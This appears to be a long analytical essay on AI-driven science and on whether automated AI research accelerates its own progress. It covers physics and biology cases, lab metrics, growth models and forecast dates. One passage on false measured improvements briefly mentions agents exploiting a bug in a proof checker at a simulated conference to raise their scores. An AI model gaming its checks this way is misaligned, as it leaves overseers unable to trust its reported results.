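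Fourteen months later Chandrasekaran (2026), a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, released *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, a proposal he had developed partly with GPT-6 Astra. He starts from null cones, the surfaces that flashes of light trace out in spacetime. Two intersecting cones enclose a region called a causal diamond. Einstein's equations constrain the possible data on the cones, so he solves these constraints first and then applies quantum rules only to the independent quantities that remain. He joins neighbouring regions by summing over all possible states of their shared boundary.

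As a check, he calculates the probability that a pair of gravitons (the hypothetical particles of gravity) appears and vanishes, and gets a finite answer. He would get an infinite one if he expanded in powers of Newton's constant before doing the sum. He also recovers the accepted formula for black hole entropy, a known correction to it, and Einstein's equations as an approximation. The theory covers only gravity in a vacuum.

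Several of the calculations and proofs came from months of exchanges with Astra that used about 400 million tokens. In October, the researcher had described how he divides such work, though in relation to another project. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that the scientist chooses the question, makes the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while the agents calculate, try alternatives and review arguments.

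Other physicists have criticized the paper severely. Jonathan Oppenheim wrote that it doesn't come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, called it a publicity stunt. Nirmalya Kajuri was more generous about the amount of work, which he thinks would have taken years without AI. iXBT's *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) reports a critic's more specific objection. Any theory of gravity has to give the same physics in all coordinates. Chandrasekaran makes this an axiom, but the critic says he has not proved that any consistent theory satisfies all his axioms.

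Oppenheim also asked Claude to review the paper, and it listed more than ten problems. Someone still has to check which are real, and that could take months, whereas Lean users could confirm the Riemann proof in a day.

Even a flawless version would still have to be tested against observation. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) distinguishes explaining a known result from predicting a new one. General relativity explained the known drift in Mercury's orbit, but physicists also wanted a prediction, and in 1919 they observed starlight bending near the sun by about the amount Einstein had calculated. Chandrasekaran compares his results with ones that physicists already accepted, and some of his formulas would be practically impossible to test. For a black hole as heavy as the sun, the entropy is about 10^77 in the usual units, and the correction he recovers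 is only in the hundreds.

### Hypotheses about biology

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents that propose hypotheses, criticize them, and compare them in a tournament. The agents then revise the winners and enter them again. Juraj Gottweis and colleagues asked it to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. In laboratory tests, several of its suggestions inhibited the growth of leukaemia cells, including a compound that researchers had not previously proposed for the disease. This is experimental evidence, but only from cells in a dish, and most compounds that work there never become treatments.

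The same system also appeared to match years of laboratory work in two days. José Penadés and his group at Imperial College London had found that certain pieces of DNA spread among many species of bacteria by acquiring tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different hosts. The co-scientist's top hypothesis was the same explanation, which the group had not yet published. New Scientist later pointed out that the system had access to a 2023 paper by the group that described how these pieces of DNA take viral tails. Penadés agreed that the parts of the answer were already in print and said that the system had put them together. Combining them was useful, but the group could recognize the answer as correct only because it had done the experiments.

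Kosmos, which Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues described in 2025, works on data that people have already collected. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code. Independent scientists checked about a hundred statements from its reports and judged 79% of them accurate. Accuracy was about 86% for statements based on data analysis but only 58% for statements that interpreted several findings together. Most new claims about the world would appear in those interpretations.

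Errors also accumulate when one conclusion depends on others. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, give the example of a purchasing agent that must complete six steps. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six succeed only 53% of the time. Similarly, an argument that needed three independent statements from Kosmos, each with a 79% chance of being right, would be sound only about half the time. Kosmos's users estimated that one run did six months of their work, but they would need some of the time saved to find the mistakes.

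### An enzyme system with two claimants

In September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The agents were looking for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes, and selected 20 for closer study. That is about 20,000 agent-hours for work that the report says would take an expert weeks or months, so the agents saved calendar time rather than hours of work.

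One of the agents found an unusual series of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, beside an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. Ordinary search programs sort genes by features people specify in advance, so they can miss an anomaly nobody expected. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the agents' records show Claude found this one by reading the DNA directly. The repeats are highly active during infection and appear as separate pieces of RNA, but nobody knows yet what the system, called ART, does. Human scientists carried out all of Anthropic's laboratory experiments.

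Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he first found them in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA more than a year ago, using the same experimental data that Claude later found. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a paper about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not access those conversations.

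If Mestre's account of his own work is accurate, two groups found the same system, which makes the biology more credible but the claim of an independent AI discovery less certain. The agents' records are evidence against simple recall, but they can't rule out that something in training made the model more likely to notice these repeats. An outside auditor could search the training data for Mestre's drafts, and the results would be better evidence than either side's statements. According to Amodei, a team at Stanford has also independently described a comparable but distinct system, so people were already close to this discovery.

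Research on ART is at roughly the stage CRISPR research had reached in 1987. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called ART's repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks released by Anthropic. Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might lead to a new way of editing genes. That is possible, though most unusual pieces of bacterial or viral DNA have not led to gene-editing methods.

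### Designs that a laboratory can test

AI does better in biology when the goal is a measurable property, such as whether a protein binds to a chosen target, which is how many drugs work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two Claude models, with little human help, designed proteins for 15 targets, and more than 20% of the designs bound. The rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. If each design has an independent 20% chance of binding, ten designs give an 89% chance of at least one success, but making more designs helps little when the chance is close to zero. An outside laboratory, Adaptyv Bio, ran the tests and released the data. Most of the targets were already well studied, which probably made the task easier.

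The Virtual Lab, another system of AI agents, worked out how to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against new variants of the coronavirus. Researchers made and tested 92 of them, and two bound better to recent variants. John Pak, who led the laboratory work, says in Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job* that the agents' approach was creative but "very reasonable".

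Robots also did the laboratory work at the University of Illinois. The peer-reviewed paper *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, by Singh, Lane and colleagues, describes a system in which AI chooses changes to an enzyme, robots make and test the variants, and the results guide the next round. People supply only the starting enzyme and a way to score it. According to CABBI (2025), the research centre behind the project, four rounds in four weeks increased one enzyme's activity 16-fold and its preference for the desired raw material 90-fold. A second enzyme became 26 times as active. The system had to choose well because it tested fewer than 500 variants of each enzyme, while a protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 variants with one substitution and about 16 million with two.

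An automated laboratory can also produce wrong results quickly. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic chemistry laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that it had made no new compounds. Its software had compared X-ray patterns with predicted crystals, and in many cases it had probably mistaken a known compound with disordered atoms for a new, ordered one. The A-Lab is an early system, and better software might avoid this mistake, but faster robots wouldn't have helped because the failure was in checking the results.

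The most advanced medical example is probably rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is usually fatal. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. A randomized trial with 71 patients was published in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 less. This is encouraging, but the groups were small and the uncertainty is large, so only a bigger and longer trial can show whether the drug works.

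The table grades the results by the kind of claim and what supports it. A designed protein counts as a solution to a posed problem because people had already specified what it should do, even though checking it takes an experiment.

| Result | Support so far | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gluon formula | Proof, checked by hand | Posed-problem solution |
| 49 physics problems | Experts' answers, some corrected | Posed-problem solutions, all small |
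| Weak force on a lattice | Proof, with some checks in Lean | Posed-problem solution |
| Quantum gravity | Agreement with accepted results; critics dispute the theory | None yet; possibly a conceptual invention |
| Co-scientist's leukaemia drugs | Tests on cells | Empirical discovery, at an early stage |
| Co-scientist's bacterial hypothesis | Experiments the Imperial group had already done | None, since people had made the discovery |
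| Kosmos's new findings | Data analysis, with frequent errors of interpretation | Candidates for empirical discovery |
| ART enzyme system | DNA and RNA data; a second group's account | Empirical discovery, with the credit in dispute |
| Binding proteins and improved enzymes | Laboratory measurements | Posed-problem solutions |
| A-Lab's new compounds | Rejected after re-examination | None |
| Rentosertib | One small trial | Empirical discovery, provisional |

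The quantum-gravity proposal is the only candidate for conceptual invention. Even if physicists came to accept it, much of the credit would go to Chandrasekaran, who says the scientist chooses the question and assumptions.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five factors that could limit even a very capable mind. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few new measurements to choose between theories. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and ethical rules restrict what anyone may do, including experiments on people. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

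He thinks most of these limits are strongest in the short run, and that over time an intelligent system can find ways around them, for example by inventing a test on cultured cells that replaces one on live animals. He also imagines AI as a biologist who decides which experiments to do, invents new methods and directs people or robots, not merely as a tool for analysing data.

He bases his argument that biology would then speed up on the field's history. A small number of advances, such as genome sequencing, CRISPR and mRNA vaccines, made much of the later progress possible. He estimates that biologists make perhaps one such advance a year and notes that the same people often make several, which suggests that skill matters a great deal. He also thinks many of these advances could have been made years earlier. If millions of AI experts made them at ten times the present rate, biology could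 achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

The argument is plausible but depends on how much of the delay was due to a shortage of ideas. People who make several discoveries also tend to have better laboratories and more money. His CRISPR example has the same problem as Wolf's, because biologists first had to find out what the repeats did. That took experiments and a larger collection of virus sequences to compare them with. More intelligence would probably have shortened the wait, but not to a few weeks.

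Amodei also expects clinical trials to become faster, partly because much of their size comes from the need to detect weak effects. The statistical reasoning is sound, since with the same variation among patients, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many people. Covid vaccines, whose effect was large, went from design to authorization in less than a year. But infection was common and the trials could count cases within months, which isn't true of most diseases.

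### The arithmetic of slow experiments

A formula that the computer designer Gene Amdahl's work made famous in computing shows how much a fixed delay matters:

Speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

Here f is the share of a project's time spent on experiments that cannot be sped up, and s is the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. Suppose a ten-year project includes five years of such experiments, so f is 0.5. If AI does the rest a hundred times faster, so s is 100, the other five years shrink to 18 days, but the project still takes just over five years, an overall speed-up of about 2.

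| Share of time on fixed experiments (f) | s = 10 | s = 100 | No limit on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Almost none of the time needed for a proof goes to experiments (f is close to zero), so mathematics gets nearly the full benefit of faster thinking. AI research is a special case because its experiments run on computers, though they still take time. In most of biology, making thinking infinitely fast instead of 100 times faster (s = 100) would make hardly any difference. Amodei's forecast amounts to a tenfold speed-up. With s = 100, the formula gives that result only if f is about 9%, but clinical trials alone often take more than half the time needed to develop a drug. His forecast therefore requires much faster experiments, or fewer of them, as well as faster thinking.

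A large s isn't guaranteed either, because many delays in science may be easy to remove once somebody finds them. Luebbert describes a test in which AI agents had to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models weren't accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. When her team gave them a program written for the task, which returns the same data for the same request every time, accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

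### Ways to shorten the experiments

The best objection to the formula is that it treats f as fixed, when AI can also reduce experimental time. One way is to choose experiments better. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, each approved drug would require two attempts on average instead of ten. No single trial would be shorter, but the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. The formula misses this gain because it measures how long one project takes.

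Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold predicts in minutes a protein structure that might take months or years to measure, but it was trained on well over 100,000 structures that scientists had measured over decades. No comparable dataset exists for how whole cells or patients respond to arbitrary changes, so a simulation of a patient would have less data to train on. An unreliable simulation could also lead researchers to accept wrong ideas.

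Laboratories can also run many experiments at once. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes how OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected a model to a robotic laboratory so that the model could design experiments and revise them based on the results. More robots could test more variants in each round, as they could at Illinois, but the next round still could not start until the previous one finished.

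These methods work best together. Suppose better choices cut the ten-year project's experiments from five years to two and a half, and four-fifths of what remains can run in ten laboratories at once. The sequential part then takes six months and the parallel part about ten weeks. With the 18 days of thinking, the whole project takes about nine months, a 13-fold speed-up. These assumptions are generous but not absurd, and under them the project would meet Amodei's forecast.

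Additional laboratories would help much less with testing a drug meant to prevent dementia over ten years, because they can't divide those years among themselves. Researchers could end the trial sooner if they had an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, that reliably predicted who would later develop dementia. AI might find a good candidate in existing medical records, where the ten years have already passed. But a drug can change such a sign without preventing the disease, so researchers would still need at least one long trial to find out whether they could trust the sign.

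## Whether AI that does AI research speeds up its own progress

Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so the field avoids many of the delays that slow down biology. AI research also produces tools that can do more AI research. OpenAI and Pachocki expect progress to accelerate as a result. But it won't necessarily accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

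Earlier technologies also helped speed up their own progress. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design software. But people still did much of the design, whereas AI could take over a growing share of AI research. Each advance in software would then speed up more of the process, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out.

### When feedback becomes acceleration

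Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. A simple version is:

Improvement in A per year = c × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of software, measured by how little computation it needs to reach a given ability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. That is a doubling of A about every nine months.
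- R is the amount of research.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra research helps. If λ is 0.7, twice as much research produces only 62% more progress, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If β is 1, a fixed research staff adds the same absolute amount to A each year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage.
- c is a constant that sets the initial speed.

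While people do the research, R depends on hiring. If AI does all of it, doubling A lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R is proportional to A. The percentage growth rate of A then rises over time if λ/β is above 1 and falls if λ/β is below 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months and β is 1.

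| | λ = 1.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 15 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 18 months |
| Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | 3 years 4 months | 30 years |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, which can't happen. A λ above 1 is also unusual, because it means doubling research more than doubles progress. But λ = 0.75 with β = 0.25 would give the same doubling times, so acceleration doesn't require a λ above 1.

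Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this kind of model to several sectors that help each other. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. With a single sector and R proportional to A, this is the same condition as λ/β above 1. They add an economic loop, in which AI raises output and the extra money pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years.

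The six-year figure depends on full automation of software research, which no lab has achieved. Davidson and colleagues say the result holds despite bottlenecks if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. That is a demanding condition, because the bottlenecks are the tasks hardest to automate.

Two members of that team, Halperin and Thomas Houlden, did the mathematical work behind an earlier essay from the research group Forethought. The essay considers three loops that could start once AI research is automated, and gives subjective estimates of the chance that each would sustain acceleration: about 50% for the software loop alone, 65% for a loop in which AI also designs better chips, and 80% for one in which AI helps to produce more of them. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. Experts gave a median of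 20% and people with excellent forecasting records gave 8%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. METR's question set a stricter condition than the essay did, because it had a deadline and didn't assume that AI research would be automated.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that a steady rate of progress can require much more research effort over time. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

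This is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it sounds. When growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research. Over those four decades chip density doubled about twenty times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. The ratio is therefore around 5, well above 1. Progress didn't accelerate because companies had to hire each engineer. If denser chips had been able to replace engineers, so that the research workforce grew in proportion to chip density, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

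For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues estimate a much lower λ/β of about 1, which is the boundary between the two cases. They get this by assuming that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. A modest error in either growth rate would move the ratio above or below 1.

Past averages may also be a poor guide if some improvements run out. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. But Genewein and colleagues say that most gains in efficiency have come from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. This is encouraging for automation because agents can already test thousands of small changes, even if they could not have invented the transformer.

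### Chips for experiments and work for people

Automated AI researchers would need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. A lab that automated its research could have a million AI researchers but too few chips to run all their experiments at once.

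How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If it can, a large research staff will get more from the same chips by choosing better experiments. If it can't, adding researchers won't produce any more progress once there are enough of them to keep all the chips in use.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well thinking can replace computing in AI research from data on research computing and wages. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the basic version, thinking and computing are good substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion. The second version accounts for the growing amount of computing that frontier experiments need as models get larger, and it finds that thinking and computing can hardly replace each other. This version seems more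 realistic for methods that only show their value in large models, but a small test may be enough to evaluate a faster way to run an existing model.

In August 2026, after OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, the share of its chips assigned to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. According to OpenAI, other experiments took up about 85% of the freed capacity that week. This is some evidence that chips were limiting its researchers' work, since they apparently had plenty of other experiments to run, but a company would avoid leaving expensive chips idle in any case.

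Better software may also need larger training runs before it helps. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which ability equals training compute multiplied by either training compute or software quality, whichever is smaller. If both start at 100, ability is 10,000, and raising software quality to 1,000 changes nothing until training compute also rises. The real effect is probably weaker, but one study they cite found that training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Labs may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the number of chips stopped growing, they might look for different methods and find them.

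People can become the bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) divides research into tasks AI can do and tasks only people can do. Better software gets more AI research out of each chip and shortens the list of tasks that need a person. Without the second gain, the first soon becomes almost worthless. If people have to do 10% of the work, research can become at most ten times as fast. To reach twenty times, their share would have to fall to 5%.

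The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing code has become the constraint at Anthropic, because Claude writes it faster than people can check it. Anthropic could let Claude do more of the reviewing, but it would then need another way to judge Claude's reviews.

### Improvement without a reliable score

Researchers can easily measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but not whether it improves a model's judgement, originality or honesty. This evaluation problem may limit self-improvement even in a lab with unlimited chips.

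Progress could speed up and then stall. Suppose training has two steps that cost $1 million each, and AI agents can improve only the first because nobody has a quick test for the second. Making the first step a hundred times cheaper cuts the total from $2 million to $1.01 million, but another hundredfold improvement saves less than $10,000. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing models run more efficiently, and less with designing new kinds of networks.

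Measured improvements can also be false. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 changes that have no effect, and each test has a typical random error of 1%. The best-looking change will seem to be about 3% better. If the agent keeps it and repeats the process, it will seem to make steady progress while the model's performance stays the same. Retesting the best-looking changes would catch this mistake, but not a change that raises the score by exploiting a flaw in the test, as the agents did when they found a bug in the proof checker at their simulated conference.

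In *The Goodhart Singularity: Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, Reed (2026) argues more broadly against the idea that general superintelligence would follow soon after automated AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks that nobody can get good at solving problems without access to them, and that they come only from slow, difficult work in the real world, so a lab could not produce them inside a data centre.

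The argument is convincing for an AI that has to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty, but weaker for AI research, because a lab's own training runs supply many real problems. Mathematicians had also written down enough problems for Claude and Astra to work on without any contact with the physical world. Reed's view is therefore compatible with a fast but narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes extraordinary at mathematics, programming and making itself cheaper to run, and improves much more slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. They add that it could spread, because a narrow system might discover how models can learn new skills from very few examples after their release, and those models could then learn much more from each real problem they met.

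### What the labs have measured

Models have become much better at tests of research skill. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But Anthropic says that public tests like this one can't show whether AI development has become faster. The labs hold that evidence, and outsiders see only what the labs publish.

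In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The ratings need an outside check because Anthropic used its own models to make them. Still, the increase is too large to dismiss as noise, unless the way the models rate research changed along with their abilities.

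Even if the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the true figure could be higher. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. This is compatible with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of a recent acceleration at the company. If progress had become 1.5 times as fast, for example, AI would have caused 40 percentage points of the 50% increase.

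Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. That assumption is questionable, since agents can easily write three lines where a person would write one. Other people at METR disagree with his modelling, and Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

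Even if Kwa is right, his result doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, because research needs more than researchers' time. By one estimate, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If researchers' output has a weight of one third in total research output and chips have the rest, doubling researchers' output raises the total by only about 26%.

OpenAI's evidence for its "research intern" is mostly about how much its staff use agents. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure shows how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could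 replace. The figure includes the hours agents work without producing anything useful.

Other figures are closer to research results. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, though they also had many more chips. Fewer of them now ask colleagues for help with technical problems, and one team has stopped holding its sessions for giving such help. The drop in requests is modest evidence, but it is good evidence because nobody was trying to raise or lower the number of people asking.

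Agents still needed a lot of supervision. Over the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure leaves out failures, so the share of all attempted tasks that agents completed alone was even lower. If they succeeded at 80% of the tasks, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help.

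In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two cases are very few, and newer models have appeared since. But the findings fit OpenAI's figures, which also show that agents could do the work but still needed people to direct it.

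AI may also be getting better at choosing what to do next in research. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research made by people and by Claude. Claude's choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. Choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than deciding which project to start, but it is part of the same skill.

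In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam finds little sign of an explosion in the public record and interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI says its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to delegate, and another AI system graded them. The success rates could therefore have risen partly because staff learned which tasks to delegate. They could also understate the gains if staff began to delegate harder tasks of the same length.

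Anthropic is more confident. According to The Decoder, it considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening in its curves, and it believes it is on a path where AI makes research much more efficient while people still choose the direction. Naam's argument about the present seems stronger, since neither lab has shown that its models are improving at twice the earlier rate. This is weaker evidence about the future, because the steepest rise in automation came in the last few months of the data.

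### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI is to what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any growth in staff or chips. They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Three numbers matter:

- The return to research, λ/β, which they put at about 1.
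- The gain in ability from better software. A tenfold improvement in software adds about 15 points to the index, if it helps as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.
- The gain in research from better models, meaning how much more research a lab does for each extra point.

Nobody has measured well how much each additional point in a model's score raises research effort. By one calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if the increase were at least 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

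They then roughly estimated the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun but that the feedback is probably getting stronger.

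In the model, 9% per point gives the loop about 0.6 of the strength it needs to keep the doubling time of A constant. With β at 1 and no new staff or chips, successive doublings of A would take about 12, 16 and 21 months. In practice, labs keep adding staff and chips, so software progress hasn't slowed like this.

The conclusion is sensitive to how fast software has been improving, and the estimates they list for this rate differ widely. The table varies only this rate and keeps their other assumptions.

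| Yearly improvement in software | Return to research (λ/β) | Gain in research needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9% per point would already be enough. But the 9% is the gain in staff output, not in the company's total research. If salaries are again a third of the cost, a fourfold gain in staff output raises total research by a factor of 1.6, or about 3% per point, which is below every threshold in the table. This excludes research that agents do entirely alone, which was small for most of the period and is now growing.

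Another method in the same paper supports the same conclusion. It estimates the gain per point from the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers and from how well a better model can replace a larger number of them. With the published estimates, a lab would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach 15%. No lab has published its share, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That part may have started near zero, but it could not grow at that rate for long without becoming most of the budget.

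The economic loop could make up the difference. If the software loop supplies 0.6 of the necessary strength, the money that AI earns would have to supply the other 0.4 by paying for chips and data. Davidson and colleagues' simulation shows why a little automation outside software can matter so much. The economic loop is slower, however, because it requires building chip factories and power stations. It can also meet local opposition. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects after protests in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

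### How to tell the two cases apart

The most obvious measure, how long software takes to become twice as good, would give little early warning. After two years, software would be about 5.8 times as good as at the start in the accelerating case (λ = 1.5) and 3.5 times as good in the slowing case (λ = 0.7). Those are average gains of 2.4-fold and 1.9-fold a year, and outsiders could easily miss the difference because present estimates of the real rate range from 2.5-fold to tenfold. After three years the difference would be unmistakable, at almost 70-fold against 6-fold, but the accelerating case would then be only five months from the point where the model breaks down.

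Labs could narrow the uncertainty much sooner by publishing how much computing they use to train each model and how they divide their research budgets. Outsiders need the computing figures to separate better software from larger training runs, and the budgets to tell whether progress sped up because AI did more of the research or because the lab bought more chips. If software kept doubling faster after the growth in chips and staff had slowed, that would be strong evidence that AI was speeding up its own progress.

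An experiment could answer the question about chips directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab give its teams randomly chosen amounts of researchers' time and computing, and see which makes more difference. Since this would be expensive, they also propose running the experiment with AI researchers instead of people, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both. If doubling the staff barely helped, adding a million AI researchers would probably not help much either.

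The kind of help agents still need would also indicate whether progress is accelerating or slowing. If it is accelerating, the share of long tasks that need a person should keep falling, even for tasks like choosing or abandoning a project. If it is slowing, agents would work more and more hours while people stayed just as busy with the same few decisions. OpenAI already records how often people step in, and could publish the figure monthly for each kind of decision.

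## What the projected dates rest on, and how earlier dates turned out

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Information traces the date to a livestream on which Pachocki said OpenAI expected AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028. eWeek, relying on Engadget, says Altman gave the same deadlines in October 2025.

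How much weight a projected date deserves depends on its basis. Some forecasters extend a measured trend, such as METR's time horizon. Anyone can check their arithmetic, but the date will be wrong if the trend changes. Labs can also use internal results. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicted significant discoveries from 2028 because this was what the company's research progress "appears to indicate". OpenAI's staff see new models months before anybody else, so this may be the best-informed basis, but outsiders can't check it, and the company raises money on its prospects. Experts often give a judgement without calculation. They can allow for things that no trend includes, such as new laws, but when they are wrong, it is hard to find out why.

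March 2028 is mainly a goal OpenAI set for itself, and the company has a lot of control over whether it meets such goals. For the research intern, it chose the deadline, wrote the definition, and measured the result. Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. This wording is loose, which makes it easier for OpenAI to announce success on time.

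### The companies' dates so far

Altman made his best-known projection in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, where he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, though it could take longer. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. The table lists this with the other main claims from the heads of AI companies. The third column gives the main basis for each claim, which in several cases is inferred from the speaker's argument.

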